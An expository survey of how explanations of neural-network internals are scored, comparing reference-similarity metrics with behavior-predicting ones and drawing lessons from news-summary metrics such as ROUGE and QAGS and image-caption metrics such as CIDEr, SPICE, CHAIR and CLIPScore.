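# Reference-matching and behavior-predicting metrics for explanations of model internals

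## Explanations of model internals and two ways to score them

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. A developer who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. Much of its output consists of short texts called explanations. To write one, a researcher or a language model (a network trained to predict and produce text) examines one part of a network and describes what it responds to or does, for example "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". A large model can need millions of these explanations.

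Many explanations are wrong or only partly right, so researchers score them. One kind of score measures how closely an explanation resembles a description already accepted as correct. The other measures whether a reader who has only the explanation can predict how the part of the model it describes behaves. One explanation can score higher than another on the first measure and lower on the second, which matters to anyone who hopes to use explanations to check a model for problems such as hidden bias or deception.

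### The parts that explanations describe

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform this list, and the last layer predicts the next token. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers (a vector), that some part of the network produces on a given input. The smallest part that researchers commonly describe is the neuron, which produces one number per token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when that number is positive.

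Single neurons are hard to describe because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. The standard example, from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, is a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

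The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its first half turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second half tries to rebuild the vector from that list. Training penalizes rebuilding errors and large or numerous nonzero entries, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. The result is x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where x is the activation vector, b a constant vector, dᵢ a fixed direction and fᵢ(x) a number that is zero or positive. Each direction dᵢ is an SAE feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at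 least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's summary for lay readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, notes that it also responded to Japanese and Russian text about the bridge and to a picture of it.

Attention heads are larger parts, which move information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is larger still: a set of components that together carry out a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit with which the small language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by role. Whichever part an explanation describes, whether neuron, feature or head, is the unit. (Oikarinen, Yan and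 Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the word more narrowly, for parts whose activation is a single number.)

Most explanations are produced in the same way. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, keep the passages that activate the unit most strongly, and have a person or a language model write a phrase that fits them all. Then they score the phrase. People once did all of this by hand, which does not scale. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Scoring is a way to validate a description, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats validation as one of three steps in reverse engineering a network, alongside decomposing it and describing its components. It considers a description a hypothesis until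 it has passed a test.

A phrase produced by this routine can fit every top-activating passage and still be wrong about when the unit is inactive, because those passages show only the unit's most typical behavior. Templeton's group checked that the bridge was reliably present when the bridge feature was strongly active, a property they call specificity. The feature also activated, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks. The group had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its description.

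### What each family of metric takes for granted

A reference is a description, written by a person or generated by an earlier automated method, that evaluators treat as the right answer. A reference-matching metric scores an explanation by how close it is to the reference. The simplest versions count shared words. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Still others have a language model rate the resemblance. All of these metrics take little compute because they don't require running the network under study again.

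Reference-matching metrics are sound only if the reference is correct and complete. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many neurons have a single correct description, because some are polysemantic and others respond to things that are hard to put into words, such as particular graphical patterns. Even sensible labels leave things out. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested SAE features whose labels describe a sentence's content rather than its form, by rewording the sentences within the same language. If the labels were complete, the features should still have fired. In English they failed to fire in 14.8% of cases in the early layers and 7.3% in a late layer, and in Russian they failed in 13 to 17%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that some published explanations of circuits by human experts were subjective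 or incomplete.

A behavior-predicting metric scores an explanation without a reference. A simulator, which is a model or a person, reads the explanation and predicts the unit's activations on test items. The score, called the explanation's predictive fidelity, is how closely the predictions match the actual activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions of the task. A language model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each text (simulation), sorts texts into activating and non-activating ones (detection), or judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the unit (fuzzing). *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adds an intervention test, in which experimenters change the unit's activation and check whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation implies.

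Behavior-predicting metrics have a better claim to measure what interpretability is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to reach some other practical goal. But relying on these scores assumes that the simulator making the predictions is competent and that the test items are fair. A weak simulator can fail even with a good explanation, and a strong one can succeed with a bad explanation by guessing from the test passages. Feldhus and Kopf raise this objection to simulation, since the simulator is itself an opaque language model. A partial remedy is to report an explanation-free baseline, which is the score that some rule gets on the same items without using the explanation.

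A controlled comparison in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows that scores based on yes-or-no judgments can miss errors about how strongly a feature activates. The experiment used 80 synthetic features, each with a known rule: high activation on one kind of input, middling activation on another, and zero elsewhere. Each feature had a correct explanation and a near-identical one that swapped high and middling. Yes-or-no scores, including fuzzing-style ones, ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. Both explanations pick out the same inputs as activating, so a yes-or-no question has the same answer under either. A score that used coarse activation levels ranked the correct explanation higher for 67 features, and the paper's own method did so for all 80.

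Feldhus and Kopf divide existing metrics into five families: predictive simulation, input-based evaluation (whether the description fits the inputs that activate the unit and no others), output-based evaluation (whether it fits the unit's effect on what the model produces), semantic similarity and human evaluation. The first three test a description against behavior, while semantic similarity matches it against a reference. Human evaluation can be either type, because some studies have people rate how well a description sums up a unit's activating passages and others have people write the labels that later serve as references. The survey's table lists ten studies that used a simulator's correlation and four that used embedding similarity, some only as a sanity check. Similarity is thus less common for language-model units, though it remains the obvious choice wherever a trusted label seems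 to exist.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, an SAE feature fires on the name of a month only when a day number follows, as in "May 4". The eight test words are three months with a day number, three months without one (as in "we moved in May") and two unrelated words, "table" and "river". The feature fires only on the first three. An earlier pipeline labelled the feature "names of months" based on its top passages, and this label serves as the reference. The two new explanations to be scored are A, "names of months of the year", and B, "the start of a calendar date such as May 4".

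| Text | Word-overlap F1 against the reference | Correlation with the feature | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "names of months" | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| A: "names of months of the year" | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B: "the start of a calendar date such as May 4" | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Word-overlap F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the explanation's words that occur in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the explanation. Three of A's six words match, and they cover the whole reference, so A has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. B shares only the word "of" with the reference, which is one of B's ten words and one of the reference's three, so its F1 is 0.15.

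Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises whenever the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they move in perfect proportion). For each test item one takes the distance of each number from the average of its own list and multiplies the two distances; the sum of these products, divided by a term that removes the effect of scale, is the correlation:

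r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The score ignores scale, so a simulator is not penalized if all its predictions are twice too high. In the example, x is the feature's real behavior, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence, and y is what a careful reader of the explanation would predict. A reader of explanation A predicts firing on all six months. The numerator is then 0.75 and the denominator about 1.68, which gives a score of 0.45. A reader of the reference makes the same predictions, so the reference also scores 0.45. A reader of B predicts every case correctly.

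Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on the items where the unit fires and one on the items where it is silent. Plain accuracy misleads when the unit is silent on most items. For example, A gets five of the eight words right, but so does a rule that ignores the explanation and always answers "silent". A's balanced accuracy is 0.70, because it is right on all three firing words and two of the five silent ones, while the rule's is 0.50.

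Balanced accuracy can still be high for an explanation that is too broad if the unit rarely fires, as is usual for SAE features. Suppose a feature fires on one word in 1,000, and its explanation predicts firing on that word and one other. Half of the predicted firings are false, yet balanced accuracy is above 0.999, while correlation is 0.71. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on real units in vision and language models by adding false labels to the correct concept until it was about twice as broad, then checking whether each metric fell. On average, correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of units and balanced accuracy for 54%.

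The same experiment shows that the choice of test items matters. When the team computed correlation on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs, a common shortcut, it detected the excess breadth for only 60% of units. In the month example, random words are rarely bare month names, so such a sample would tend to contain "May 4" and "river" but not "we moved in May". Without the three bare months, A and B both score a perfect 1.0. B's perfect score on the full set may also be misleading, because the explanation "any word before a number" would score 1.0 too. The set has no item such as "table 4", where a word other than a month comes before a number.

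The invented reference's score of only 0.45 for predicting its own unit is close to a measured value. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the labels used as the gold standard for SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3 out of 100 by simulation. Some of that shortfall may come from the simulator rather than the labels, which is the same difficulty with the predictor as before.

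### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can be one without the other. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but isn't the program's real reason. They think this combination of plausible and unfaithful may be the worst of all. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same distinction for current models, whose fluent and persuasive explanations can hide that an answer rests on a spurious cue. Sun also compared methods that highlight the important words of an input and found that closer agreement with the words human annotators had marked went with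 a lower score on one standard test of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human gold labels should not be used to test faithfulness, because they reflect what people think the model should do. Their argument is about explanations of a model's decisions, and it applies only partly to explanations of units. The objection applies fully when the reference for a neuron is a guess made from twenty passages, but when the reference comes from careful experiments, agreement with it is some evidence of faithfulness. In the month example, the reference is plausible but wrong about all three bare month names.

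Predictive fidelity is closer to faithfulness but is not the same thing. Matching predictions show that an explanation has captured the model's reasoning only if equal behavior means equal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in much of the literature but do not endorse it. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem with its neuron explanations, which describe a correlation between text and activation, so even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on text unlike the test passages.

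### Three charges against similarity

Scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference may favor the wrong ones. This suspicion combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One criticism of similarity metrics is that they reward fluent wording. Plain word-overlap F1 does not, because it ignores word order, so "months names of" gets a perfect score of 1.0 against the reference. Metrics that compare longer runs of words, or that rely on a language model's judgment, could reward fluency. Testing this would require varying the fluency of explanations while holding fixed what they predict.

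The convention charge is that the metrics reward the phrasing annotators usually choose. Word overlap does badly here. "Any month from January to December" leads to exactly the same predictions as explanation A, but it scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference, while A scores 0.67. Embeddings and language-model judges should fix much of this, since they are meant to recognize paraphrases. A stock phrase that outscores an unusual one of equal or better accuracy would be evidence for the charge.

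The most serious objection is that reference-matching rewards copied errors. A scores higher than B because A repeats the reference's mistake about bare month names, while B corrects it. A more exact similarity metric would only penalize B more reliably, because B does differ in meaning from the reference. This objection applies only where the reference is wrong. Researchers can measure how often that happens by scoring the reference on how well it predicts the unit's behavior, alongside the explanations that differ from it.

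## News summaries scored by word overlap and by factual accuracy

Researchers in automatic summarization had to choose between scoring similarity and scoring accuracy well before interpretability researchers did, and they have often checked their scores against human judgment. A summary describes an article much as an explanation describes a unit, and a reference summary, usually written by a journalist, serves as the accepted description. Summaries are easier to verify than explanations because anyone can read the whole article, while researchers can only sample what a unit does.

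### How ROUGE is computed

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced the field's standard family of scores. ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In its original form it is a recall score:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams that the summary shares with the reference) / (n-grams in the reference)

Later papers usually report F1, the combination of precision and recall used in the month example. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference has m words and the summary has n words, recall is L/m and precision is L/n.

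Lin gives the example reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the first 0.75 and the second 0.50. But it doesn't give credit to an accurate summary that uses different words, as two further candidates (invented here) show. All scores are F1.

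| Summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the gunman killed police" | No | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "officers fatally wounded the attacker" | Yes | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The false summary uses the same four words as the reference in a different order, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. One of its three pairs of adjacent words matches, and its longest common subsequence is two words out of four. The accurate summary shares only "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1/4, its precision is 1/5 and its F1 is 0.22.

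Adding a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving its ROUGE scores high. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" added after "am". Scored against the first sentence, the second has a ROUGE-1 of 0.93 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.77.

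### Overlap scores and factual errors

Most of the evidence on real summaries comes from two collections of news articles. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference is a set of bullet points that editors wrote to accompany the article. In XSum, it is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the summarizer is given only the rest. The main studies appeared between 2020 and 2023 and tested systems much weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. Their findings about the scores are less dated because ROUGE is still calculated the same way.

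In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 XSum articles for content that the articles did not support. Four systems each produced such content in 73 to 79% of their summaries. One summary said that a UKIP leader, Nigel Goldsmith, had become mayor of London, but the article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination. That summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100, compared with an average of 30.0 for the system that wrote it. Across all the summaries, ROUGE had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 with faithfulness to the article. The correlation was 0.43 for an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another and did not use the reference summary.

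The team then used the classifier to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that fall was unavoidable because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Maynez and colleagues warn that the classifier is easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence, and recommend using it with ROUGE.

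ROUGE looks better in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts rated the output of 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and *SummEval* used Kendall's tau to compare each system's average rating with its average automatic score. When there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.53 with consistency (factual agreement with the article), 0.52 with fluency, 0.41 with relevance and 0.25 with coherence. Averages over many summaries are less noisy than single scores, which explains some of the difference from XSum. Copying probably explains more. These systems took much of their text straight from the article, and the average length of the copied passages, which is measured without the reference summary, had a tau of 0.65 with consistency.

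ROUGE-1 tracked fluency and accuracy equally well, so these figures give little support to the claim that overlap scores reward fluency at the expense of accuracy. They don't refute it either, because the systems rated lowest for consistency were also rated lowest for fluency, and a score that tracked only one of these qualities would have appeared to track both.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, examined which errors each score catches. Annotators checked 2,250 summaries from both collections sentence by sentence and sorted the errors by type. Some systems and collections have more errors than others, so a score can appear to detect errors when it only distinguishes the collections. The team therefore reported partial correlations with the human judgments, which control for system and collection. These were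 0.12 to 0.14 for ROUGE, and no score they tested exceeded 0.27. ROUGE-L was best at catching content that appears nowhere in the article and worst at catching errors about who did what to whom, such as "the gunman killed police". Its correlation with the human judgments was higher when the team left those errors out.

### When the reference is the problem

The annotators in the XSum study also checked the references and found unsupported content in 76.9% of them. Most of it was presumably true, because a journalist writing an opening sentence knows things that the rest of the article leaves out. A summarizer trained to imitate such sentences has to invent the extra facts, and about 90% of the best system's summaries with unsupported content were wrong. The CNN/DailyMail references have other faults, including clickbait and links to other stories. On all four qualities, the SummEval experts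 gave them lower average marks than the first three sentences of the article.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, measured how the quality of reference summaries affects the scores based on them. Annotators rated the XSum references 4.1 out of 5 for coherence but judged only 37% of them faithful to the article. On XSum, ROUGE-L's rank correlation (tau) with human ratings of the summarizers was 0.71 for coherence and −0.27 for faithfulness, so it tended to rank the less faithful systems higher. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were better on content, its tau with relevance was 0.72. BLEURT, which uses a trained language model to compare meaning, had a higher tau with relevance there (0.81), but its tau with faithfulness on XSum was still −0.08.

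Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers for new references, which annotators rated as far more faithful. When these replaced the XSum originals, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness changed from negative to positive. This is strong evidence that reference-matching rewards copied errors, because the team changed the references but not the scoring formula. It also means that overlap scores can be useful when the reference is good.

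A good reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, and a system can raise its score by learning the reference's style. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared GPT-3, which received only an instruction, with two systems whose training included reference summaries. For 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC, three people per article chose the summary they most preferred. A majority chose GPT-3's summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, while the second-place system in each set was chosen for 36% and 30%. On the standard test articles, however, GPT-3's ROUGE-L was only 24.7 on CNN and 20.6 on XSum. BRIO, which was trained to match each collection's references, scored 31.4 and 41.0.

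The other trained system, T0, had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on the three collections whose references were in its training data, and lower scores on the fourth, Newsroom, whose references were not. We would expect this pattern if ROUGE rewards following the references' conventions, though four collections are too few to be sure. The human votes are weaker evidence about accuracy, since participants chose by their own taste and were unanimous for GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of articles. However, Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries.

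### Question-answering scores

One way to score a summary without references is to test whether it leads its reader to correct answers. QAGS, proposed by Wang and colleagues, first picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers. One model writes questions to fit those answers, and QAGS keeps 20 of the questions. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the average word-overlap F1 between the two sets of answers.

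In one example, a summary of a rugby report said that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" is answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the overlap is zero. A question about who died would also expose the error in "the gunman killed police". Word overlap does little harm here because it compares short answers rather than whole summaries, though it would still penalize an answer that named the right person in different words.

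QAGS is close in design to a behavior-predicting score. The article corresponds to the unit's real behavior, the summary to the explanation, and the question-answering model to the simulator. On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of factual consistency, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1 and 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On 239 XSum summaries, its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1.

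QAGS did worse in later tests. Pagnoni and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.06 over both collections and 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail alone, although QAGS caught who-did-what errors better than other types. The two studies used different summaries. Wang and colleagues took their CNN/DailyMail summaries from a single older system, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that QAGS did markedly better on such systems than on newer, pretrained ones. The high early figure may therefore reflect the kinds of errors older systems made.

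A question-answering score of the same general design did even worse in the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues, where its correlation with faithfulness was 0.04. Some of their examples suggest why. One summary with unsupported content said that a coal mine had collapsed, and the question generated from it was "What type of mine has collapsed?" The question assumes the collapse happened, and any article that mentions a coal mine will supply the answer "coal". The two answers match, which raises the summary's score despite the unsupported content. An interpretability simulator that guesses activations from the test passage inflates scores in a similar way.

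QAGS also doesn't penalize omissions, because all of its questions come from the summary. A summary that copied one trivial sentence from the article would get a perfect score. *QuestEval* (2021) adds a second set of questions to catch omissions. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), a model writes these from the article, another component weights each by importance, and the score depends on whether the summary can answer them. An explanation of a unit can likewise be correct but cover only part of what the unit responds to, so it needs the same kind of test, using inputs chosen without looking at the explanation.

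*QuestEval* reported much better agreement with human judgments than earlier scores, but its rankings disagreed with people's when GPT-3 was among the systems compared. Goyal and colleagues found that it ranked T0 first on CNN articles, scoring it 0.78 and GPT-3 0.72, although a majority in the human study had picked T0's summary as the worst for 67% of the CNN articles. On XSum it ranked BRIO first, although BRIO was the system people liked least on BBC articles. *QuestEval* mainly tests content, so it need not match readers' preferences exactly. Goyal and colleagues thought the likelier problem was that its designers had chosen and tested its components on older systems, which made different kinds of errors. *QuestEval* avoids one source of bias by not using a reference summary, but its score depends on the models that write and answer the questions.

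### Where ROUGE works, and where it stops working

The case for ROUGE has always been practical. Lin estimated that even simple human judgments for one large evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours, while ROUGE takes almost no time and gives the same result on every run. In early tests, it also agreed well with human scores. On single-article summaries from a 2002 evaluation of 14 systems, ROUGE-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with those scores. The correlation was 0.84 on a similar task in 2001, and 0.55 to 0.83 on 100-word summaries of several articles at once.

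The judges behind these correlations scored each summary by how much of a human-written summary it covered. Lin's tests therefore showed that counting shared words is a good substitute for a person who compares a summary with a reference. Lin did not test whether either method detects false statements.

The early evaluations also included systems of very different quality, which are easy to rank. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They then recomputed tau using only pairs of systems whose scores were that close. Their best estimate was near zero, so a typical published improvement was almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer. Some of the weakness comes from the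 human ratings, since two rounds of rating on different samples of 100 articles would produce rankings that correlate at a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

Overlap scores are unreliable for telling similar summaries apart, whatever the summaries' quality. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (2019) found that scores which agree on average summaries disagree strongly on high-scoring ones, which suggested that the problem lay with good summaries. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared only the systems that people had rated highest. Correlations with human judgments fell on two sets of summaries, in places below zero, but ROUGE-2 held up on one set and improved on another. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiments and found the same disagreement in any narrow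 band of scores, including among poor summaries. A similarity score for explanations could likewise separate a sensible description from an irrelevant one and still be useless for choosing between two plausible candidates.

Even large ROUGE differences were unreliable when systems differed in style. People preferred GPT-3's summaries even though they scored about seven points lower on average, and researchers had generally trusted differences of five points or more.

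Reference-based scoring is still in use. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) chose it over human raters and language-model judges because it is cheaper, faster and easier to reproduce. Because the original references were poor, the paper replaced them with summaries written by large language models, and used three sets of human ratings to check whether this improved ROUGE-L, BLEURT and BERTScore (which compares word embeddings). The older studies did not test language models as direct judges of summaries, so their low correlations don't apply to such judges. Model-written references also bring back the convention problem, since a system that writes like the reference model may score higher for that reason alone. Interpretability researchers take the same risk when they treat labels from an earlier automated pipeline as correct.

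## Image captions scored by reference similarity and by accuracy

Captions are even easier to verify than news summaries because anyone can compare a caption with its photograph. A caption describes the photograph in a sentence or, in newer systems, a paragraph. The references are captions, often five, that people wrote for the same photograph. In MSCOCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, annotators also outlined the objects in each picture, so a program can count some false statements without human raters.

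### CIDEr and SPICE

Researchers first scored captions with ROUGE and with BLEU, a precision-based score from machine translation. Both give a stock word as much credit as an informative one. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, weighted each n-gram by its rarity:

weight = (the n-gram's share of the caption's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it)

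If the collection has 1,000 images, the log term is 0 for a word that occurs in the references of every image and about 6.2 for a word that occurs in the references of only two. The weights of a caption c form a vector g(c). CIDEr compares it with the vectors of the m references s₁ to sₘ and averages the results:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when the texts share no weighted n-gram. The final score averages the results for n-grams of one, two, three and four words. Papers usually report a rescaled version that can exceed 100.

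Averaging over references was also meant to fix a flaw in BLEU, which credits the best match with any reference, so one poor reference can make a poor caption look good. Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure closeness to what most people wrote, knowing that the captions people like best are often not the most typical. With 48 references per image, CIDEr agreed with human raters on 84% of caption pairs. As in Lin's tests of ROUGE, the raters judged which text was closer to a reference, not which was more accurate.

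Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) objected in *SPICE* that shared phrases are a poor guide to shared meaning. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share the five-word phrase "standing on top of a". SPICE first breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations. The first caption yields *girl*, *court*, *girl is young*, *girl is standing*, *court is tennis* and *girl on top of court*. SPICE then computes the F1 score between the candidate caption's items and those of all the references combined, counting synonyms as matches. The girl and giraffe captions share no items, so their SPICE score is 0.

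Fifteen systems entered a 2015 captioning contest on MSCOCO. Across these systems and a set of human captions, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. For single captions from another collection, SPICE's advantage nearly disappeared, with a Kendall's tau of 0.45 against CIDEr's 0.44. SPICE ignores grammar, so it does not measure fluency directly.

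### Invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captions name things that are not in the picture. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

To compute CHAIR, a program searches each caption for 80 types of object, using a list of synonyms, and checks whether each object it finds is in the image. Its list of objects in the image combines those that annotators outlined with those named in the human captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions, and the outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables. CHAIR does not compare the caption's wording with that of the human captions.

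The comparison covered systems that focus on particular regions of the picture and simpler ones that don't. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object. Systems with higher CIDEr scores usually invented objects less often, but there were exceptions. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around detected objects, had the lowest rate, although two other systems had higher CIDEr scores.

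Changing a system's training objective provides stronger evidence because its design stays the same. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five systems trained the usual way, to predict the next word of human captions, with versions trained to maximize CIDEr.

| System | CIDEr, usual training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Captions with an invented object, usual training | Captions with an invented object, trained on CIDEr |
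|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose in all five systems. The rate of invention rose in the three systems where it had been lowest, stayed level in one and fell slightly in the other. After another system was trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3 and its rate of invention fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, although people had rated the two versions about equally good.

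One photograph shows a woman on a phone, with no bench in the picture. A caption that said she was sitting on a bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while one that said only that she was talking on a cell phone had 0.54 (the table's scores are multiplied by 100). SPICE also scored the inaccurate caption higher. Across individual captions, the absence of invented objects had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.26 with CIDEr and 0.22 to 0.32 with SPICE.

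Most invented objects were plausible for the scene. Dining tables were the most common, often after the word "sitting". Systems that invented more objects tended to make errors that a text-only language model would also make. Plausible guesses often match a reference caption, which may be why training on CIDEr encouraged them. An explanation of a neuron could score well on similarity in the same way, by naming something that usually accompanies what the neuron responds to.

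CHAIR misses wrong colors, counts and actions, and it doesn't penalize omissions. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that it also needs a predefined list of object types. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed captions of up to 512 tokens. Rohrbach and colleagues recommended CHAIR as a supplement to the standard scores. Adding it to CIDEr raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

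### Comparing the caption with the picture

CLIPScore does without references. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. For a caption vector c and an image vector v, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosines they observed rarely went above 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. On expert ratings of captions for Flickr photographs, CLIPScore had a tau of 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr. CLIP might have seen those photographs in training, so the team also tried 250 private ones that had never been online. On these, CLIPScore picked the caption that most raters preferred in 86% of cases. In *Evaluation of Automatically Generated Video Captions Using Vision and Language Models*, Lebron,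 Graham and colleagues scored video captions against the middle frame alone. On the 2020 edition of a video benchmark, CLIP's similarity correlated at 0.37 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for CIDEr.

CLIPScore does badly when a good caption depends on information outside the picture. On pairs of captions for New York Times photographs, it matched human choices only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, a word-matching score that also counts synonyms. The test favored METEOR because raters were choosing the caption closer to the published one, but many news captions contain names and events that nobody could check from the image. CLIPScore also undervalues captions with a personal tone. When a literal caption was paired with a personal one, CLIPScore scored the literal one higher in 80% of pairs, although people found the personal one more engaging in 65%.

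### Human captions that score below machine captions

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues rated the accuracy and coverage of captions separately in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021). Their protocol, THumB, gives each caption 1 to 5 points for precision (whether its statements are correct) and 1 to 5 for recall (how much of the important content it covers). The overall score is the average of the two, minus penalties for faults such as poor fluency. The team rated one human caption and four machine captions for each of 500 MSCOCO images, without knowing the source of each caption.

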